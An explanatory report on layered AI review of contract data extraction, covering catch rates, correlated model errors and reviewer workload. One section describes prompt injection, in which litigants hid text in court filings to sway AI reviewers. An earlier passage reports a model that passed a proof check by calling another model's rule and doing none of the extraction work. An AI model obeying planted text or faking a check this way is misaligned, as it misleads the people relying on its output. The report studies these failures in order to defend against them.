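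Accepting any answer that at least three models agreed on would have passed 62.2% of the fields without a check, but 23.0% of the accepted answers would have failed an exact match, and about 11% would have been wrong in meaning. A stricter rule accepted only unanimous answers on low-difficulty fields. It passed 26.3% of the fields, and 3.4% of those failed an exact match. The stricter rule might save more checking on a contract table with many plain facts, since only 7 of the 22 fields in these papers counted as easy.

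### Agreement without an answer key

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between models, which a company may be tempted to use in place of a catch rate because it can measure agreement on its own contracts without any human answers. The study used 96 documents that set out who may join a clinical trial, with conditions such as a minimum age or a maximum weight. One model turned the numerical conditions into a formal rule. Another read the same text and wrote a program to decide who was eligible. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then tested whether the program and the rule always gave the same result.

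When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs in separate sessions, the two versions agreed on 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest pair tested, agreed on only 34.4%. In 42.7% of the documents, they extracted incompatible limits for the same condition.

These figures are for whole documents, so a single difference counts as disagreement. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, agreement fell from 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight or more. A company extracting 20 fields per contract should compare field by field, because if any difference sent the whole contract for review, people could have to read most of the 5,000.

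The two sessions also had different instructions. One asked for a literal reading, and the other asked the model to work out what the trial's designers intended. This difference caused some of the disagreements, so two models with identical instructions would probably agree more often. Maji had no human answers for these documents to show which version, if either, was right when the two conflicted, so the study gives no catch rate.

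The study is more useful as a warning that agreement between two models may not show that the extraction is correct. In an early version of the test, both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. They agreed on 50 of 52 documents at the first attempt because neither had to read the source. Two models that work from the same faulty scan of a contract, or from the same search results, can agree for a similar reason.

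In another case, GPT-4.1-nano found no numerical limits in the text and wrote a program that just called the other model's rule. The program passed the proof. Similarly, a checking model that can see the first model's answer could copy it, and a program that compared the two values would record a match.

Models can also disagree because the rule for a field is unclear. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) describes a field for the reason police stopped a driver. Some people recorded erratic driving as suspected intoxication and others as a traffic violation, and models split in a similar way. Flags on such a field can't usefully be counted as catches or false alarms. Rewriting the instruction and extracting the field again is a better use of effort than checking the flags one at a time.

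The same study found that repeated runs of one model generally agreed more with each other than with another model or with the human answers. This is another reason not to rely on rerunning the first model. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system for extracting clinical-trial evidence that tries to make disagreement more informative by giving its two agents different views of a document. One gets the whole publication, including figures, and the other gets only text from pages that a search step selects. The paper reports that errors concentrate where the agents disagree, which fits the results above, but it gives no catch rate.

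### Reviewing finished work

A reviewer that sees the first model's answers might do better than one that starts from scratch. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on this. It used 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 generated all of them. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Song ran 900 review sessions, 90 for each of ten set-ups, and excluded 44 from the main analysis because of failed calls or doubtful records.

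The table gives the average results per session. The last column shows how many of a reviewer's reported problems matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | What it had | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Finished work only | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work and original request | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Finished work only | 29.3% | 29.2% |
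| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work and original request | 24.9% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Finished work only | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and original request | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as a sub-agent | Work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, original conversation | Its own earlier work in view | 28.3% | 26.2% |
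| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass | Its earlier work and first review in view | 22.7% | 21.0% |

In a typical session, no reviewer found half of the planted errors, and about two-thirds or more of the problems each reviewer reported matched no planted error. Song counted any unplanted fault as a false alarm, so some of these may have been real faults that Claude had made by itself. The results don't give the kind of false-alarm rate used for contract fields, because a tutorial has no fixed number of correct items to divide by.

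Using a different model did not always produce a better review. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its overall score was not significantly higher than that of Claude in a new session, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors than Claude did. Which model did better also depended on the material. Song compares the reviewers by F1, a score that combines the two percentages in the table. On code, Claude in a new session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 (with the original request) scored 37.2%. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%, and every set-up with a different model scored higher than every set-up with Claude. Contracts are more like tutorials than code, so this result mildly favors using a different model, though it is based on only ten tutorials.

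Pairs of reviewers found more errors. In one set of runs, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the total only to 58.0%.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work where both could be compared, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the pair combined different models. The 56.7% is also the highest result for any mixed pair. Across the different combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs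 of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

When Claude was asked to look again in the same conversation, it found fewer of the planted errors than on its first pass, and a larger share of the problems it reported matched no planted error. This was the only set-up with an overall score significantly below that of Claude in a new session. But the prompt for the second pass told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so it was bound to leave out some errors it had already listed. Combining the lists is a fairer test. In one set of runs, Claude's two passes together found 53 of the 150 errors, while its first pass plus a GPT-5.4 review found 77. A second pass in the same conversation is therefore a poor use of a second model call, though its own score makes it look somewhat worse than it is.

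Reviewers also rated how serious each problem was. Those from other developers rated 70.0% of their real finds as major or critical, along with 54.7% of the problems that matched no known error. Checking only the problems with these ratings would remove about 45% of the false alarms but also miss 30% of the real finds.

### How far Song's results apply to contracts

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The study has one author, and no one checked by hand whether the matching program had paired findings with planted errors correctly. The program could credit a reviewer who named the right line but described a different fault. It also compared words with descriptions in Korean, while 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Song reports these problems. A reanalysis of a separate dataset of 900 responses from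 older models found no detectable advantage for mixed pairs.

The bigger obstacle to applying these results to contracts is that Song's reviewers had no source document, so they had to spot wrong facts from their own knowledge or notice that something useful was missing. A model checking contract extractions has the contract and a list of 20 specific questions. It should find a larger share of the errors than Song's reviewers did, so the 20% to 40% range can't be used to estimate its catch rate. The finding that a fresh review by a capable model adds more than a second look in the same conversation is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how reviewers work rather than the material they review.

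A second model can miss most errors even with access to the source if the job is badly set up. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* planted 39 errors in a table that a person had extracted, by changing dates, swapping the contents of columns and rows, and inserting random sentences. It then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the table and the original documents, with a prompt that stressed comparing them carefully. The model found two of the 39 errors (5%).

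The model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. It also had to check the rows for five long documents at once, with many open-ended text fields in each row. A contract system that makes one call per field, or even per contract, gives each call much less to check. The result is mainly a reason to plant some errors before trusting a checking model that reports few problems. This model had reported no major errors in the same table before the researchers planted any.

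### Self-checking and merged answers

A company could skip the second model and ask the first to correct its own work. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 on 58 medical trials. Each model extracted data from a paper, then received its extraction back with the paper and revised it. Li and colleagues also tried merging the three models' answers. The merging model used any answer that at least two models agreed on, and otherwise preferred the one with the highest stated confidence.

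Recall here means the share of required facts that a model extracted correctly. Without any checking, it averaged about 57% across models and types of data. Self-review raised recall by 1.8 percentage points and merging raised it by 5.9, though the improvement from merging was not statistically significant. Of the roughly 43% of facts that the models initially missed or got wrong, self-review recovered a net 4% and merging about 14%.

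Merging helped weak models most. Merged recall was 14.3 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's alone, but 0.3 points lower than Grok 3's alone. The lower recall is a drawback of majority voting, since two weaker models can outvote a better one. If the company instead flagged disagreements for a person to review, that person could still choose the better model's answer.

In the same study, prompts written for each medical topic, which named the outcomes to look for, raised average recall by 14.8 points, more than twice as much as merging. Missing values made up 87.8% of the errors across all the methods, and naming the facts in the prompt can prevent some of those before any checking starts. For the supplier contracts, it makes sense to try the cheaper step of improving the first model's instructions before paying for a second model.

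*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports a somewhat larger benefit from self-checking on easier fields. For background facts about 36 studies, a self-reflection prompt raised the share of error-free answers from 81.6% to 85.0% for ChatGPT-4o, from 92.4% to 93.5% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 90.2% to 91.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Errors fell by a net 14% to 18%, although gains this small could be due to chance. All six models in these two studies are now old, but neither result suggests that self-checking can replace a separate extraction, which exposed more than half of the errors in Khan and colleagues' test.

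### Citations, accounts and official records

Tests that report both errors caught and false alarms are easier to find for citations and financial statements than for contracts. *AtomCite* (2026) tests whether the cited page of a long document supports a claim, which closely resembles checking an extracted value against the page it came from. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that look for invented references in bibliographies. *FinVerBench* (2026) plants errors in financial statements, and one of the checkers it tests is an ordinary program that applies accounting rules.

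| Test | Checker | Errors caught | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AtomCite* | The best of the systems compared | 97.3% to 98.6% | 5.4% to 12.3% |
| *HALLMARK* | Models that look up references in databases | 97% to 99% | 43% to 48% |
| *HALLMARK* | A cautious rule-based program | 82% | 5% |
| *FinVerBench* | A program that applies accounting rules | 52.8% | 0% |

The figures for *AtomCite* are the most hopeful for contracts, but a partly supported claim counts as an error in the catch-rate column and as correct in the false-alarm column. Under the least favourable scoring, the system flagged 24.4% to 29.9% of correct citations. Plain contract fields leave less room for partial support, because a notice period of 60 days is either right or wrong, but summaries of liability clauses would raise the same difficulty.

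The models in *HALLMARK* raised so many false alarms because they tended to flag a reference as soon as any one database failed to return it. No database is complete, so many genuine references were missing from at least one. A model checking contracts could make the same mistake if it treated a failed search for a clause as proof that the clause doesn't exist.

At an error rate of 2%, the rate assumed for the contracts, only about one in every six to ten flags was correct even for the most precise models in *HALLMARK*. For some open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), only one in every 35 to 39 was correct. The rates in the table imply that about one in four of the cautious program's flags would be correct. It misses more errors than the models with database access, but the people checking its flags would have far less reason to start ignoring them.

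The accounting program in *FinVerBench* raised no false alarms when it used only relationships that held exactly in the correct statements. Its catch rate depended almost entirely on whether it had a rule for the number. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors and 14.2% of errors in year-to-year comparisons. The size of the error made little difference, since the program missed large and small errors alike when no rule covered the figure. Rules for a contract table would have similar gaps.

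*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Portugal used for about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. GPT-4o extracted values from applicants' invoices and other documents, and a program compared them with what the applicants had entered. The program flagged mismatches for a reviewer to check and marked matches as needing no check.

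In a test on 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the field checks, and 88% of the system's outputs were accurate. Marques and colleagues say that the system rarely missed an error by wrongly clearing a field, which they call a "false positive". They call false alarms "false negatives", and they chose a stronger model partly to reduce them. The 88% figure counts both kinds of mistake together, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate.

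False alarms took time to check, and some reviewers lost confidence in the system after seeing errors that were mostly minor or false alerts. Reviewers could skip three-quarters of the field checks in the test, but their productivity rose by only about 20%, so the percentage of skipped fields is a poor measure of the time a company will save.

A reference standard can itself contain mistakes. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model filled in forms from cancer patients' notes and matched the routinely recorded values 83.8% of the time on the test set. People who reviewed those recorded values corrected about 7.5% of them.

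Mistakes like these can distort a company's own test of a checking model. If the company scores flags against old, unverified contract data, the test may count a correct flag as a false alarm. If 2% of the first model's fields and 7.5% of the reference values were wrong, most of the apparent errors would be mistakes in the reference. The company would need people to check the disputed values against the contracts before it could rely on the test's results.

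## Why do two models miss the same errors?

Suppose the checking model extracts all 20 fields from each supplier contract again and gets 2% of them wrong. If its errors were independent of the first model's, it would fail on only 2% of the 2,000 fields that the first model got wrong, so the two models would share 40 errors in 100,000 fields. Comparing their answers would catch the first model's other 1,960 errors, or 98%.

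Real pairs of models catch far fewer errors than independent models would. The two models that Khan and colleagues tested were wrong far more than 2% of the time, but if their errors had been independent, comparing their answers would still have caught about 88% of them. The comparison caught 58%, because the models tended to go wrong on the same fields.

### The chance that both models are wrong

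For any one field, the probability that both models get it wrong is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here p is the first model's error rate, q is the checking model's error rate on the same fields, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term, pq, is the probability that both models are wrong if their errors are independent. The correlation r is 0 when the errors are independent, positive when the models tend to fail on the same fields, and negative when one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

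The square root converts r into a probability. If each model scores 1 on a field it gets wrong and 0 on a field it gets right, the variance (a measure of spread) is p(1 − p) for the first model's scores and q(1 − q) for the checking model's. By definition, r is the amount by which the true joint probability exceeds pq, divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Rearranging that definition gives the formula.

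For the supplier contracts, with both models wrong on 2% of fields, it gives these results:

| r | Shared errors in 100,000 fields | As a share of the first model's 2,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 138 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 530 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 51% |
| 0.75 | 1,510 | 76% |

A correlation of only 0.05 more than triples the number of shared errors. When errors are rare, pq is so small that even a weak correlation makes the second term larger than pq.

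A low r can also mislead when the two models differ in accuracy. If the first model is wrong on 2% of fields and the checking model on 10%, r can't go above 0.43. At that value, the checking model is wrong on every field the first model got wrong.

Shared errors don't all escape detection. If the first model gives a notice period of 30 days, the second gives 45 and the right answer is 60, both are wrong but the mismatch still puts a flag on the field. Let m be the share of shared errors on which the two wrong answers match. The catch rate of a comparison is then

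s = 1 − m × (probability that both are wrong) ÷ p

With r at 0.5, the catch rate for the contracts is 49% if the two models' wrong answers always match and 69% if they match 60% of the time. So a company needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same item and how often their wrong answers then match.

### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro

The best recent figures for calculating r on an extraction task come from the orthopaedic test mentioned earlier, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026). The two models separately extracted 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients, 384 fields in all. A surgical trainee then graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

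| | Gemini correct | Gemini partially correct | Gemini incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 correct | 315 | 8 | 5 | 328 |
| GPT-5.2 partially correct | 2 | 28 | 1 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 incorrect | 9 | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 326 | 37 | 21 | 384 |

Of 384 fields, GPT-5.2 fell short of a fully correct answer on 56 and Gemini on 58. If these failures were independent, the models would share about 8 of them (56 × 58 ÷ 384). They shared 45, a correlation of about 0.75. If we count only answers graded incorrect, we would expect between one and two shared errors by chance, but there were 15, a correlation of about 0.63. The same calculation gives roughly 0.5 for the older pair of models in Khan and colleagues' study.

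The paper's headline result is that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields, or 95.1%, but the rows of its table add up to 339, or 88.3%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the paper also gives the range across the eight studies as 72.9% to 95.8%, which matches the table. The average could hardly be 95.1% when the best study reached only 95.8%.

Comparing the two models' answers would have caught GPT-5.2's 11 flawed answers on fields that Gemini got fully right. Whether it would have caught the other 45 depends on whether both models gave the same flawed answer. Vivekanantha and colleagues say that the models gave the same correct or partially correct response in 342 fields. If the responses themselves matched, 27 of those 45 were matching partial answers, and a comparison would have caught at most 29 of GPT-5.2's 56 flawed answers (52%). But the 342 may instead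 be a count of matching grades, since both models were graded correct or both partially correct on 343 fields.

An r of 0.75 is probably higher than a company would see on plain contract fields. The strict grading marked an average without its range, or a count without its percentage, as only partially correct, and most errors were minor omissions like these. Both models also used the same prompt, and any mistake in the reference standard would have counted against both.

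The shared failures were also concentrated in certain studies and types of field. One of the eight studies accounted for 13 of the 45. Neither model made an error in the 32 fields for basic facts, such as a study's first author and year, but both failed on 10 of the 64 fields for details of the repeat operation.

### Some fields are harder than others

This bunching alone can produce a correlation, even between models with nothing in common. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 contract fields are hard and each model gets 30% of those wrong, but only about 0.5% of the other 95,000. Each model still has an overall error rate of 2%. If the models' errors are independent within each group, they would share about 450 errors on the hard fields (5,000 × 0.3 × 0.3) and about 3 on the easy ones. That is more than ten times the 40 expected if errors were independent across all fields, and it gives an r of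 about 0.21.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same run only once in a million runs.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results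 with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. The difference was significant at the 99% confidence level, according to a passage that Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-software engineers, quotes on his blog.

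*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes these joint failures partly to ambiguous specifications. That can't be the whole explanation, because Knight and Leveson had rewritten their specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. They also asked the programmers which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

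A second version still has some value despite their result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models in place of the students. Groups of three programs that voted on the answer were still more reliable, on average, than single programs. *Probably not*, a University of Washington lecture slide, describes the likely benefit of extra versions as additive, not multiplicative. A second model will therefore remove some of the errors in the contract data, but a company can't estimate how many remain by multiplying 2% by 2%.

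Knight and Leveson also pointed out a flaw in two earlier experiments. Both had treated an output as correct whenever the two versions agreed, so they could not detect an error that both versions made. Any company testing layered review could make the same mistake.

### Similar training, similar mistakes

Two language models can miss the same errors because their developers train them on overlapping collections of text, mostly use the same basic design, and refine them in similar ways.

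*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using published answers from two leaderboards. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

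Newer models seem no better in this respect. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. On the questions that models got wrong, those that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (That figure would be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed.)

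These percentages correspond to m in the catch-rate formula, but they come from questions with only a few possible answers. A contract field can be wrong in more ways, but the document often contains only a few plausible values. The catering contract contains two notice periods, 30 and 60 days, and a model that misses the amendment will almost certainly answer 30. For a field like this, m could be close to 1.

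More accurate models make more similar errors. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' analysis implies that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy than if both are average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, coming from the same company added about 7 points, higher accuracy about 5, and a shared underlying architecture 8.

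Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared each of 130 models with models from other developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind a company would use for extraction.

Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel and colleagues start from an older measure called error consistency. If a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, independent models would be right together or wrong together on a share of questions equal to

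a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of items if their errors were unrelated. Error consistency is their agreement above this chance level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. This older measure is flawed because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' version counts them as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was in each option.

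The same reasoning helps in reading a vendor's claims about agreement between models. Two models that are each right on 98% of the contract fields should agree on about 96% of them if their errors are independent. If they agree on 99% at the same accuracy, they share most of their errors. A company that chooses the pair with the highest agreement may therefore get the one that catches the fewest errors.

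Manrique and colleagues' grouping of models should be read with the same caution. They found that models clustered by ability rather than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they grouped the models by overall agreement, so strong models would cluster together even if their errors were independent.

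The majority vote in Manrique and colleagues' study is stronger evidence that models share errors. If the 15 models had made errors independently at their measured accuracies, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. It was right on 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus doesn't help and that only better models or better sources will. That follows for voting, where the majority's answer is used. In layered review, a person checks any field on which the models disagree, so one dissenting model is enough to flag an error. But using all 15 models this way would create many flags, since they were all right on only 31.1% of the questions.

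A checking model can have the same problem when it grades answers instead of extracting them again. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers using only their own knowledge. Every judge was more generous to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice test. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key, because any error another model shared with the key counted as correct. The bias should be smaller when the judge can read the contract, since it relies less on its own knowledge, but neither study tested that.

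The highest published correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar refinement from human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but didn't test them separately. The figures overstate how alike the models are, because an outcome nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. A contract's end date can be read from the document rather than predicted, so these correlations are a poor guide to extraction.

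### The same flawed input

Even two unrelated models will both fail if the document they are given is wrong or incomplete. If a scanner turns "60 days" into "50 days", two models that read the scanned text correctly should both answer 50, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

The hardest questions in Manrique and colleagues' test include several failures of this kind:

- Two questions concerned a government resolution that the models didn't have. No model answered the first correctly, and only one answered the second.
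- One question was ambiguous, and all 15 models got it wrong.
- One question contained a mistake that its reviewers had overlooked. An answer option read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one model gave the expected answer.
- On two questions, the right answer was "both" or "none". All 15 models failed these, and Manrique and colleagues say that models tend to prefer a concrete option that looks plausible.

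The supplier contracts have similar problems. Staff may have filed an amendment in another folder. For a contract that renews every year, "end date" could mean the end of the first term or of the current one. A clause can state a notice period of "sixty (30) days". And if models tend to give a concrete answer rather than "none", two of them may enter the same liability cap for a contract that has none, perhaps using the insurance limit from another clause.

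In the last case, the document is fine and both models tend to make the same error, so a better scan wouldn't help. In the first three, more capable models might detect a problem, but only if the prompt lets them report it instead of requiring a value.

### Text planted to steer AI readers

Some faults in a document are deliberate. Anyone who supplies a file can hide instructions for AI models in text that software will read but people are unlikely to notice, a technique called *prompt injection*. This is a shared-input failure because both models receive the same hidden text. If it leads both to the same false value, their answers match and the field goes into use without a human check.

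This has already happened in court filings. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself in Connecticut hid text in several filings that told any AI system reviewing them to favour his side. He continued after the court warned him, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. On 6 August 2026 the judge took away his right to file electronically. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the decision as apparently the first in the United States to punish such an attempt against a court.

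A Connecticut resident's attempt to hide instructions for AI in court documents failed for reasons unrelated to how well AI models resist such text. National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It* explains that the court doesn't use AI to decide filings and that the judge had read the motion on paper. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, a Russian news story based on reporting by the American outlet 404 Media, says a court employee had noticed odd gaps in the documents.

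404 Media also asked ChatGPT to rule on the motion, and ChatGPT ruled against it. When the journalists asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they cast doubt on the filer's good faith. This is mildly encouraging, but it was one test on one document, and a model's own account of what it ignored is weak evidence.

In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court found that two lawyers had hidden text in a filing to make the court's AI system, Galileu, treat the filing leniently. Galileu flagged and blocked the passage before the model processed it, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. The court fined the lawyers about US$16,000.

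A company can screen supplier contracts in the same way, by comparing the text that software extracts from each file with the text visible on the page. A person should check any file where the two differ before either model reads it. Screening after the models have extracted the data is too late, because the review may already have accepted an answer because both models gave it.

### The same instructions

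A company that wants comparable answers will usually give both models the same prompt, as Vivekanantha and colleagues did. Any fault in the prompt then affects both models. Suppose the prompt defines the notice period as "the number of days stated in the termination clause". Two models that correctly follow this definition will both return 30 for the catering contract and miss the 60, which is in an amendment.

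Knight and Leveson describe a remedy tried by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who had two software specifications written independently and checked them against each other before anyone started programming. The check exposed faults in the specifications. In another experiment, one person wrote three specifications, each in a different specification language. Knight and Leveson dismissed their independence as "syntactic only", since that person's misunderstanding could end up in all three.

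For contracts, this means asking two people who know the documents to independently define each of the 20 fields, then comparing their definitions. This takes perhaps a day and resolves an ambiguous field once instead of in 5,000 contracts. Asking a model to reword the first prompt is like using the single author with three languages.

The company could also keep both definitions and give one to each model. That would expose more shared errors, but it would also add false alarms. In Maji's experiment, differing instructions caused some of the disagreements. It is better to settle the definitions first and reserve the flags for disagreements about what the contract says.

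### Which remedies work

No study has tested the main remedies against each cause of shared errors. The table is therefore an inference from how each cause works.

| Cause | Another developer's model | A different form of input | A rule-based check | A person with the full file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training | Helps somewhat | Helps little | Helps where a rule covers the field | Helps |
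| Bad scan | Helps little | Helps | Helps if the value looks impossible | Helps |
| Missing attachment | No help | Helps if the second source is complete | Helps if a program looks for references to missing documents | Helps if the person can find the attachment |
| Ambiguous definition or faulty prompt | Helps little | No help | Helps little | Helps if the person may question the definition |
| Planted text | Unreliable | Helps | Helps if screening comes first | Helps |

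Switching to another developer's model is the easiest change and works better than running the first model twice, but people probably expect too much of it. Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that it reduces matching errors by only a few points. Two developers may even be offering the same model. On Helm, one model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Mixed pairs did better in Song's experiment, but that may have been because of one strong reviewer rather than the mixture.

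A company can instead choose a pair by testing several candidate models on a sample of contracts with carefully checked answers, and counting how often each candidate gives the same wrong answer as the first model. The best checking model is the one with the fewest matching wrong answers, which may not be the most accurate one. Kim and colleagues similarly advise calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers. However, if the first model is wrong on 2% of fields, a sample of 50 contracts will contain only about 20 of its errors, too few to separate two candidates unless one is much better.

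Changing the second model's input helps more with errors caused by faults in the document. The first model could read the extracted text while the second reads images of the pages. A misread digit or hidden passage in the text would then reach only the first model, so the two answers would probably differ. The second model should also get the whole contract file, so that it doesn't depend on the search step that chose pages for the first. Models can misread images too, so the false-alarm rate will probably rise.

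Rule-based checks are the most independent of the automatic options, because a program that adds up fees shares no training with a language model. Goel and colleagues also recommend formal consistency checks alongside AI judges. However, this independence depends on how well the rules are written. If the person who misunderstood "end date" in the prompt also writes the rule for it, the rule will confirm the wrong date.

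People's errors aren't fully independent of models' errors either, or of each other's. Knight and Leveson's programmers didn't use language models, yet their programs still failed on the same test cases. Most of the published reviews that Xu and colleagues checked had used two human extractors and still contained errors. Unlike the other remedies, though, a person can notice that a page is missing or that a question makes no sense, and ask someone about it.

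That advantage is lost if people see only the flagged fields. When both models return 30 for the catering contract, the field isn't flagged, so nobody reviews it. Adding more or better reviewers wouldn't change that. Reviewers have to spend some of their time on randomly chosen unflagged fields, with the whole contract open and the models' answers hidden until they have written down their own.

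## How does the human workload change with the error rate?

If a company replaces its first model with one that makes a tenth as many errors, its reviewers' workload will fall by far less than 90% unless false alarms also become rarer. This is because most flags are false alarms when the extracted data is highly accurate.

### Counting the flags

In a table of N fields, Np are wrong. The checking model flags a share s of these, which gives Nps flags on real errors. The other N(1 − p) fields are right, and it flags a share f of them by mistake. Adding the two together gives

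flags = N[ps + (1 − p)f]

The share of flags that mark real errors is ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f], and the number of errors the company accepts without review is Np(1 − s).

The table applies these formulas to the 100,000 contract fields, assuming a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. These rates are close to what Khan and colleagues' results imply for two separate extractions.

| Error rate | Errors flagged | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are real errors | Errors accepted unseen |
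|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,000 | 4,800 | 16,800 | 71% | 8,000 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 5,700 | 8,700 | 34% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 1,200 | 5,880 | 7,080 | 17% | 800 |
| 1% | 600 | 5,940 | 6,540 | 9% | 400 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 5,994 | 6,054 | 1% | 40 |

The error rate falls 200-fold from the top row to the bottom row, but the number of flags falls less than threefold, so people still have more than a third as many flags to check.

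### The false-alarm floor

Rearranging the first formula shows why:

flags = N[f + p(s − f)]

If the first model made no errors, people would still have to check Nf flags, which is 6,000 for the contracts. Each percentage point of error adds only 540 more, so halving the error rate from 2% to 1% cuts the number of checks by less than 8%.

Half of the flags are false alarms when the error rate p equals f ÷ (s + f), where s is the share of errors that are flagged and f is the share of correct extractions that are flagged. That rate is about 9% here, and below it most flags are false alarms. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer checks about 11 flags for each error found, and at 0.1% about 100.

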